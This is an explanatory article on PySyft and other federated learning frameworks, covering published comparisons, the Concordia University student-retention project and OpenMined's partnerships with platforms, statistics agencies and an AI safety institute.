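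In 2018, PySyft let a researcher work on data remotely, one operation at a time. In version 0.9, she can submit a function that the data owner reads first. TensorFlow Federated and the older PySyft each fit into the syntax of one machine-learning library, which the German IT consultancy inovex counts as a major advantage. People who already used that library had little to learn, but others had to switch.

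The design also affects speed. In a typical experiment, 10 clients split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and train for 20 rounds with 10 local passes per round. In batches of 32, they process about 375,000 batches. Flower sends the model to each client and back once per round, which makes 400 transfers. A system that sends a message for every operation would need millions of messages. PySyft's developers later reduced the number of messages with "plans", recorded sequences of operations that a worker could run after a single message.

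### Later comparisons

*Comparative analysis of open-source federated learning frameworks* (Riedel, Schick and colleagues, 2024) scored 15 frameworks on 15 criteria covering features, interoperability and user-friendliness. Flower came first with 84.75 per cent, and Fedlearner came last with 24.75 per cent. Riedel, in *In the Jungle of Federated Learning Frameworks*, attributes Flower's result to good documentation, moderate development effort and simple installation on small devices. That article is a guest post on Flower's website, but Riedel works at the University of Ulm and the study appeared in a journal.

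*A Comprehensive Comparison of Federated Learning Frameworks*, a 2025 study by Boekhoff, Awick and colleagues from the University of Oldenburg and the German Aerospace Center, narrowed 29 frameworks to five: PySyft, Flower, FATE, FedML and OpenFL. Each had a recent update, support for real devices and a high popularity score based on GitHub stars and forks. But Boekhoff and colleagues had to leave PySyft out of the tests because, to the best of their knowledge, it had dropped native federated learning after about version 0.5.

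The remaining four frameworks trained models on MNIST with the settings in the example above. OpenFL's model learned fastest, followed by Flower's and FedML's, while FATE's stalled for several rounds.

In Boekhoff and colleagues' feature table, PySyft 0.9 has a cross for almost every federated learning function, and for tutorials and example code. The same cross can mean "not supported", "no information" or "not applicable". OpenMined did publish PySyft tutorials, so the cross for tutorials probably means that there were none on federated learning.

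Chen, Zhang and Zhao (2024) write in *FedModule* that PySyft's rapid development left some versions without federated learning. They fault TFF for being unable to run on several machines and Flower for supporting only synchronous training, in which the server waits for all the selected clients before it averages. Their own framework, FedModule, meets all four of their criteria. Juan Fernández's master's thesis, *Analysis and Implementation of Different Open-Source Federated Learning Frameworks* (2025), lists PySyft and TFF but tests Flower, FederatedScope and Nvidia's NVFlare.

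According to that thesis, TFF was still receiving code changes in the last week of March 2025, so Google had not abandoned it by then. But Boekhoff and colleagues did not include it in their final five, and the most recent comparison omits it too.

That comparison is by Süwer, Klemm and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-center End-to-End Medical Data Mining with FL-Net*. They judged 14 frameworks on five requirements for clinical research:

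| Requirement | PySyft | Flower |
|---|---|---|
| Converts each site's data to a common, validated form | No | No |
| Secure access that the data owner controls and can audit | Yes | Partly |
| Reusable, versioned workflows | Partly | Partly |
| Finds suitable patients before training without exposing records | Partly | Partly |
| Links each result to the code and approvals behind it | Partly | Yes |

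None of the 14 met all five requirements, but FL-Net, which Süwer and colleagues built themselves, did. They say they do not intend the table as a ranking, and they based the marks on published descriptions without running the software.

PySyft's full mark for secure access is the most informative result because it reflects the owner's approval step, which OpenMined has worked on since moving away from federated learning. Flower has no such step for the use of clinical data and offers audit logs only as an enterprise feature.

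Flower's advantage in the last row is less convincing. Süwer and colleagues give Flower full marks because a researcher's notebook can record the whole run, but mark PySyft down because a result loses its link to the code request once the researcher retrieves it. PySyft users work in notebooks too, so by the same rule PySyft should also get full marks.

### Do these results apply to version 0.9?

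Most of this evidence concerns older versions of PySyft that work differently from version 0.9. Version 0.9 runs the researcher's whole function as ordinary Python, so it avoids the separate handling of each operation that made the 2018 version slow. The Boston Housing training should therefore take about as long as in plain PyTorch, plus a fixed delay to start the job and return the result. For an hour-long job, even a ten-second delay would hardly matter.

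This is an inference from the design, since neither Boekhoff and colleagues nor Süwer and colleagues timed version 0.8 or 0.9. It would be easy to test by running the same function directly and through a datasite, then comparing the times. Waiting for a person to read the code probably takes much longer than either run, and the team that used PySyft on student records also regards the burden of remote data science as mainly operational.

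For a group of hospitals that wants to train a shared model, Boekhoff and colleagues were right to leave PySyft out, despite the objection. To use PySyft, someone would have to write the averaging loop that Flower provides, and every hospital would have to approve the training function. The functions in the 0.9 example are single-use, so 20 rounds at ten hospitals would take 200 approvals unless the owners set a policy that allowed repeated runs.

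## PySyft on real data: the student records project and other deployments

Reading every program before it runs would soon become tedious for ten hospitals training a shared model, but it is more manageable when one institution holds the data and a few outsiders want to study it. The best-documented case of this kind is at Concordia University Wisconsin, a private American university with about 6,500 students. *A Privacy-Preserving Framework Using Remote Data Science for Inter-Institutional Student Retention Prediction* (Fields, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at Concordia, Marquette University and Georgetown University each built a model to predict which Concordia students would leave after their first year.

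John Fields, who led the project, taught at Concordia while working on a PhD at Marquette. A small university has few student records to train a model on, and a model trained at one university may do badly at another, so he wanted universities to work together. But a US law, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act, restricts the release of student records without consent.

### Two servers and a reviewer

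The team ran PySyft 0.9.2 on two servers. The "low side", on Microsoft's cloud, held only mock data, and all the researchers could log in to it. The "high side", a Dell workstation locked away at Concordia, held the real records and had no internet connection. Fields and colleagues call this setup semi-air-gapped because an administrator could still reach the workstation from a laptop over SSH, a protocol for encrypted remote login. A fully air-gapped machine has no network link at all.

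An analysis went through these steps:

1. Concordia removed names and other identifying details from the records and loaded them onto the high side.
2. The data owner generated mock records with the same columns and put them on the low side.
3. Each researcher wrote a model with scikit-learn, a standard Python library for machine learning, and tested it on the mock records.
4. The data owner read the submitted code, checking for malicious instructions, for outputs that broke the rules and for technical mistakes.
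5. The administrator copied approved code to the high side, where it ran on the real records.
6. The totals and scores went back to the low side. The researcher could then revise the model and submit it again.

Fields and colleagues considered three ways of making the mock data. Two used the Synthetic Data Vault, a library that learns the statistical patterns in real records and generates artificial ones with similar patterns. The researchers tested it on Faketucky, a public practice dataset of invented students. Models trained on the artificial records were 71 per cent accurate, compared with 86 per cent for models trained on the original ones, and adding differential privacy made the models worse.

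For the Concordia records they therefore used a cruder method, partly because learned patterns can reveal facts about real people. This method fills each column with random values of the right type, such as a grade average between 0.0 and 4.0. Their range for the ACT, a college entrance test, is 1 to 34, although the actual scale ends at 36. If 34 was the highest score in the class, even this method revealed something about the real students, though hardly anything important.

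Scores on the mock records were meaningless, so researchers had to submit code, wait for the review and check the scores on the real records to find which settings worked best.

### Thirteen months to the first run

OpenMined's *NAIRR Project on Privacy-Preserving Student Retention Research* gives the dates. NAIRR, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, is a US government programme that provides researchers with computing power, data and software.

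| Period | Events | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|
| March–April 2024 | Fields has a first call with OpenMined; Marquette offers server space; the PySyft tutorial runs there on sample data | Technical |
| May–October 2024 | Fields submits a proposal and secures a server at Concordia; the NAIRR pilot approves the project | Funding approval |
| November 2024–January 2025 | Concordia approves the infrastructure; its ethics board approves the study; the team finishes deploying the servers | Approvals, with some installation |
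| January–15 April 2025 | The team loads data, tests the system and makes the first run on private records | Technical |

Funding and approvals took about eight of the 13 months. Any study of these records would have needed the ethics board's consent, with or without PySyft. The project needed approval for servers and technical support partly because PySyft 0.9 requires a machine that someone maintains.

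OpenMined reports that Fields's first installation of PySyft took more than two months and "significant technical support", but that he installed it in two hours at a later hackathon. OpenMined credits better documentation and his growing expertise. A newcomer at another university would have the documentation but not the expertise, so would probably need more than two hours. OpenMined is also inconsistent about the first attempt, since its timeline has the tutorial running by the end of April with "light-touch support".

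OpenMined describes the run on 15 April as the first time an "external researcher" queried private educational data through a privacy-preserving pipeline. The code came from Ruchitha Thota, the project's graduate assistant. Fields and colleagues list her as a member of Concordia, the university that owned the data, so she was external only in that she worked without direct access to the records. The first runs for Marquette and Georgetown would be a better milestone, but OpenMined doesn't date them.

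### How well the models predicted

The records covered 720 students who started in 2021, of whom 528 stayed and 192 left. Each record had 48 variables, including test scores, credits earned, financial aid and use of support programmes. The researchers trained their models on 80 per cent of the records and tested them on the other 144.

For the students who left, precision is the share of those flagged by the model who really did leave. Recall is the share of all leavers whom the model flagged. The F1 score combines the two:

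F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for leavers and stayers, so the smaller group counts as much as the larger one.

| Researcher's university | Precision, leavers | Recall, leavers | F1, leavers | F1, stayers | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concordia | 0.79 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.695 |
| Marquette | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.695 |
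| Georgetown | 0.85 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.690 |

A model that predicted every student would stay would have a macro F1 of about 0.42, so these models did learn something. But they would be of limited use to a university that wants to help students before they leave. If the test set has the same proportion of leavers as the whole class, it contains about 38 leavers. A model with a recall of 0.37 to 0.42 would find 14 to 16 of them and miss 22 to 24. The Marquette scores correspond to 23 flagged students, of whom 16 left and 7 stayed.

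The other two rows don't fit a test set with 38 leavers. Finding 15 of 38 gives a recall of 0.39 and finding 16 gives 0.42, so 0.41 is impossible. Both rows do fit a test set of 46 leavers and 98 stayers, in which the Concordia model found 19 leavers and the Georgetown model 17. Fields and colleagues say that the split preserved the proportion of leavers, but two of the three researchers seem to have used a different split. If so, the three models were not all evaluated on the same test set, and their near-identical macro F1 scores are partly a coincidence. The samples are also so small that a 0.05 gap in recall is about two students.

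Fields and colleagues attribute the low recall to the imbalance in the data. Almost three-quarters of the students stayed, so a model trained to make as few mistakes as possible will predict that most doubtful cases stay. Some students presumably also leave for reasons that none of the 48 variables records, such as illness in the family. PySyft did not cause the low recall, because it ran ordinary scikit-learn code on the real records, and Concordia would get the same predictions by running that code without PySyft.

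The usual remedies are to penalize the model more for missing a leaver than for raising a false alarm, or to give it more leavers to learn from. SMOTE does the latter by blending the records of similar real leavers to create artificial ones. In earlier work on a comparable class, Fields and colleagues used SMOTE to raise F1 for leavers from at most 0.13 to between 0.82 and 0.89. Such a large improvement is suspicious because it can occur when artificial records end up in the test set, although they say they applied SMOTE during training. They left testing SMOTE within PySyft for later.

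OpenMined claims the three similar scores confirm that the workflow did not reduce model quality "relative to working directly with the data". The scores can't confirm this, because all three models went through the same workflow. Someone free to explore the real records might have noticed useful patterns that random mock data lack. Concordia could test this by giving one more researcher direct access and comparing the results.

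### What went wrong, and what the reviewer caught

Fields and colleagues report that the Docker deployment was unstable and that programs sometimes failed because a researcher's packages differed from those on the server. Their own two servers also ran different versions of Python, 3.10 on the low side and 3.12 on the high side. They responded with written setup instructions, a shared Docker image and a rule that code had to run on the mock data before researchers submitted it.

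Differential privacy sometimes produced invalid values (NaN, or "not a number"), mostly when the team standardised columns in which nearly all students had the same value. Standardising means subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. In such a column the variance is close to zero, so noise can probably push the estimate below zero, and a negative number has no real square root.

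OpenMined's engineers helped with fixes, and the team began rejecting invalid inputs and gave each column its own privacy budget, a limit on ε. But the budgets add up across columns, so with ε = 0.1 for each of 48 columns, a student's whole record has a weaker guarantee of ε = 4.8.

The most serious privacy problem came from a legitimate request for individual students' classification weights, which Georgetown needed for its analysis. The other outputs were totals and averages. Models tend to be more confident about records they were trained on, so a list of individual scores can help someone work out who was in the training data. The data owner spotted the problem in the code and had noise added to the weights before release instead of refusing the request. Fields and colleagues don't give the value of ε, so it is hard to know how much protection the noise provided.

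This is a good argument for human review, since PySyft would have run the code as written once someone approved it. But the reviewer has to understand machine learning and privacy, and every revision of every model adds to the workload. Fields and colleagues don't report the number of submissions or how long each took to read, which another university would need to know to plan for the work.

Reviewers can also approve results that look harmless separately but together reveal private information. Suppose Concordia approves the average grade of ten nursing students, 3.10, and a month later the average of the nine women among them, 3.20. The one man's grade is then 10 × 3.10 − 9 × 3.20 = 2.20. A minimum group size of five would allow both requests. To catch this, the reviewer has to compare each request with all the earlier ones. Fields and colleagues acknowledge the risk and recommend logging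 and differential privacy as further defences.

### What the project left untested

All the private records came from one university, so the project did not test whether a model trained at Concordia works at Marquette. Fields wanted universities to cooperate partly to find that out. OpenMined lists projects with several data owners as a next step.

The team also excluded neural networks, because their gradients and internal values can reveal training data and would need stricter review. This is a considerable restriction, since most of PySyft's early development was about neural networks.

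Fields and colleagues present the method as a practical alternative to federated learning for small collaborations, but no one compared the two, because there was only one data owner and federated learning involves several. They rate the privacy risk of remote data science as "low" and that of federated learning as "moderate", but they didn't attack either system to measure it.

The project also had a lot of help from OpenMined's staff, who worked on setting up, maintaining and customising the servers, helped Thota get started and advised on privacy. OpenMined warns that future projects should plan for this kind of support, though it hopes SyftBox will cut installation to a day.

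### Larger partners, smaller tests

OpenMined has announced partnerships with much bigger organisations than Concordia, and one of the first was with Twitter. OpenMined's *Announcing our partnership with Twitter to advance algorithmic transparency* describes a plan to test whether outside researchers could study Twitter's private data without receiving a copy. The researchers were supposed to reproduce Twitter's internal findings, according to OpenMined's *Syft featured in Guide on PETs in Official Statistics*.

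No results seem to have come out. *Twitter's Transparency Theater*, from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, recounts that Elon Musk bought Twitter, fired the teams in charge of transparency and closed its research interface. These changes would be enough to explain the lack of results.

The Twitter project did lead to a more productive one. After a terrorist murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019, governments and technology companies formed the Christchurch Call to fight extremist content online. In September 2022, its leaders announced an initiative to study recommendation algorithms with OpenMined's software. OpenMined reported that Microsoft pledged $500,000.

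The first phase ended in November 2023. *OpenMined*, an entry in the UK government's catalogue of techniques for checking AI systems, lists deployments at LinkedIn and the French video site Dailymotion, and four outside researchers who queried them. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) also mentions a similar collaboration with Twitter, which the government's entry does not list as a deployment.

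In a real test on private data, LinkedIn opened about 70 million rows to remote queries, according to OpenDP, a project that develops differential privacy software. Each row recorded the top post in a user's feed during one session. LinkedIn required differential privacy for every query and set the privacy budgets. Dailymotion also relied on mock data and code review. Beers and Toner report that the researchers found the site's algorithms did not disproportionately recommend highly suggestive videos.

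OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* adds that the top 10 per cent of Dailymotion's videos received 75 per cent of recommendations, and that LinkedIn spread its recommendations more evenly. These are real findings about private systems, but none of those OpenMined highlights is about terrorist content, the reason for the Call. The companies could also refuse any question. Beers and Toner suggest that laws may be needed to make companies accept important research they would rather decline.

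The government entry goes further, saying that privacy, security and intellectual property are "no longer legitimate barriers" to outside oversight. OpenMined evidently wrote that text, since it invites readers to "contact us via Slack", so it shouldn't be read as the government's own view. The entry also repeats the warning in OpenMined's release notes against running pilots on private data without OpenMined's help.

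National statistics agencies have been more cautious. The US Census Bureau, Statistics Canada and Italy's Istat planned to match records across borders in three phases, using open data first, then synthetic data, then private data. Mitchell (2024), in *A New Model for International, Privacy-Preserving Data Science*, reported for the Census Bureau that the agencies had finished the open-data phase. They had run one match between Italy and Canada in February 2024 and another between the United States and Canada in May.

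OpenMined's *Bridging Borders, Protecting Privacy* says the American-Canadian test matched "census records" by name, date of birth and address, and returned only a count, 813. Named census records are not open data, so these were presumably synthetic. The Census Bureau's working paper, *A New Model for International Privacy Preserving Data Sharing*, likewise describes matching synthetic data to build confidence before trying private records. OpenMined expected the synthetic phase to take place in 2025, and no results from private data appear to have followed.

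OpenMined's announcements tend to describe slightly more progress than its partners' reports do. OpenMined wrote in December 2024 that the United Nations' shared computing platform "has deployed and tested PySyft". The United Nations' *Report of the Committee of Experts on Big Data and Data Science* (2024) lists testing and deployment among the platform's uses, but it lists the same work again as a plan for 2025. The committee also reported "high barriers for adoption" of privacy technologies at statistics agencies. A newer pilot will train models across borders with a library that combines Syft and Flower. OpenMined describes the pilot as under way and gives no results.

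In October 2023 the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce also announced OpenMined as a partner, one of 11 organisations in a network that Hogarth (2023), the taskforce's chair, described in a progress report. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which ran a trial in 2024 with OpenMined and the AI company Anthropic. The aim was to test a model without revealing its parameters to the institute or the test questions to Anthropic.

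OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes how the model and the questions went into a secure enclave, a protected area of a processor that even the machine's operator can't look into. The enclave issues a certificate showing which code it ran, so each side could check that only the approved test had run. Beers and Toner report that the test took less than two hours once everything was in place.

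But the model was GPT-2, which anyone can download, and the biology questions were also public. OpenMined later conceded that the trial "did not accomplish the central milestone" of a test with real secrets on both sides. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that PySyft has since been used in such a test on a company's own model.

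### The help researchers need

After two years as a NAIRR partner, OpenMined had come to see hands-on support as part of its product. In *Two Years In* (March 2026), the foundation says that listing software on a portal is not enough, because its tools require someone to understand each project's data, institutional rules and collaborators. A year earlier, *One Year In* reported that researchers need training, documentation and continuing help as well as access.

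Many researchers who could use PySyft have little background in privacy technology, so OpenMined has been drafting simpler descriptions to help them choose the right tool. It also complains that in NAIRR's first year, applicants had no clear way to appeal a rejection, and OpenMined had few chances to talk to them before reviewers decided. It says the approval process improved a good deal in the second year. Better software would not have fixed those approval problems or shortened Concordia's wait for its ethics board.

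Most of the proposals OpenMined receives involve health data. Süwer and colleagues found that few federated learning studies in this field reach clinical practice. OpenMined's next supported project, led by a professor at Indiana University, will use small language models inside protected hardware to remove identifying details from medical records. In March 2026, the project had approval to start but no results.
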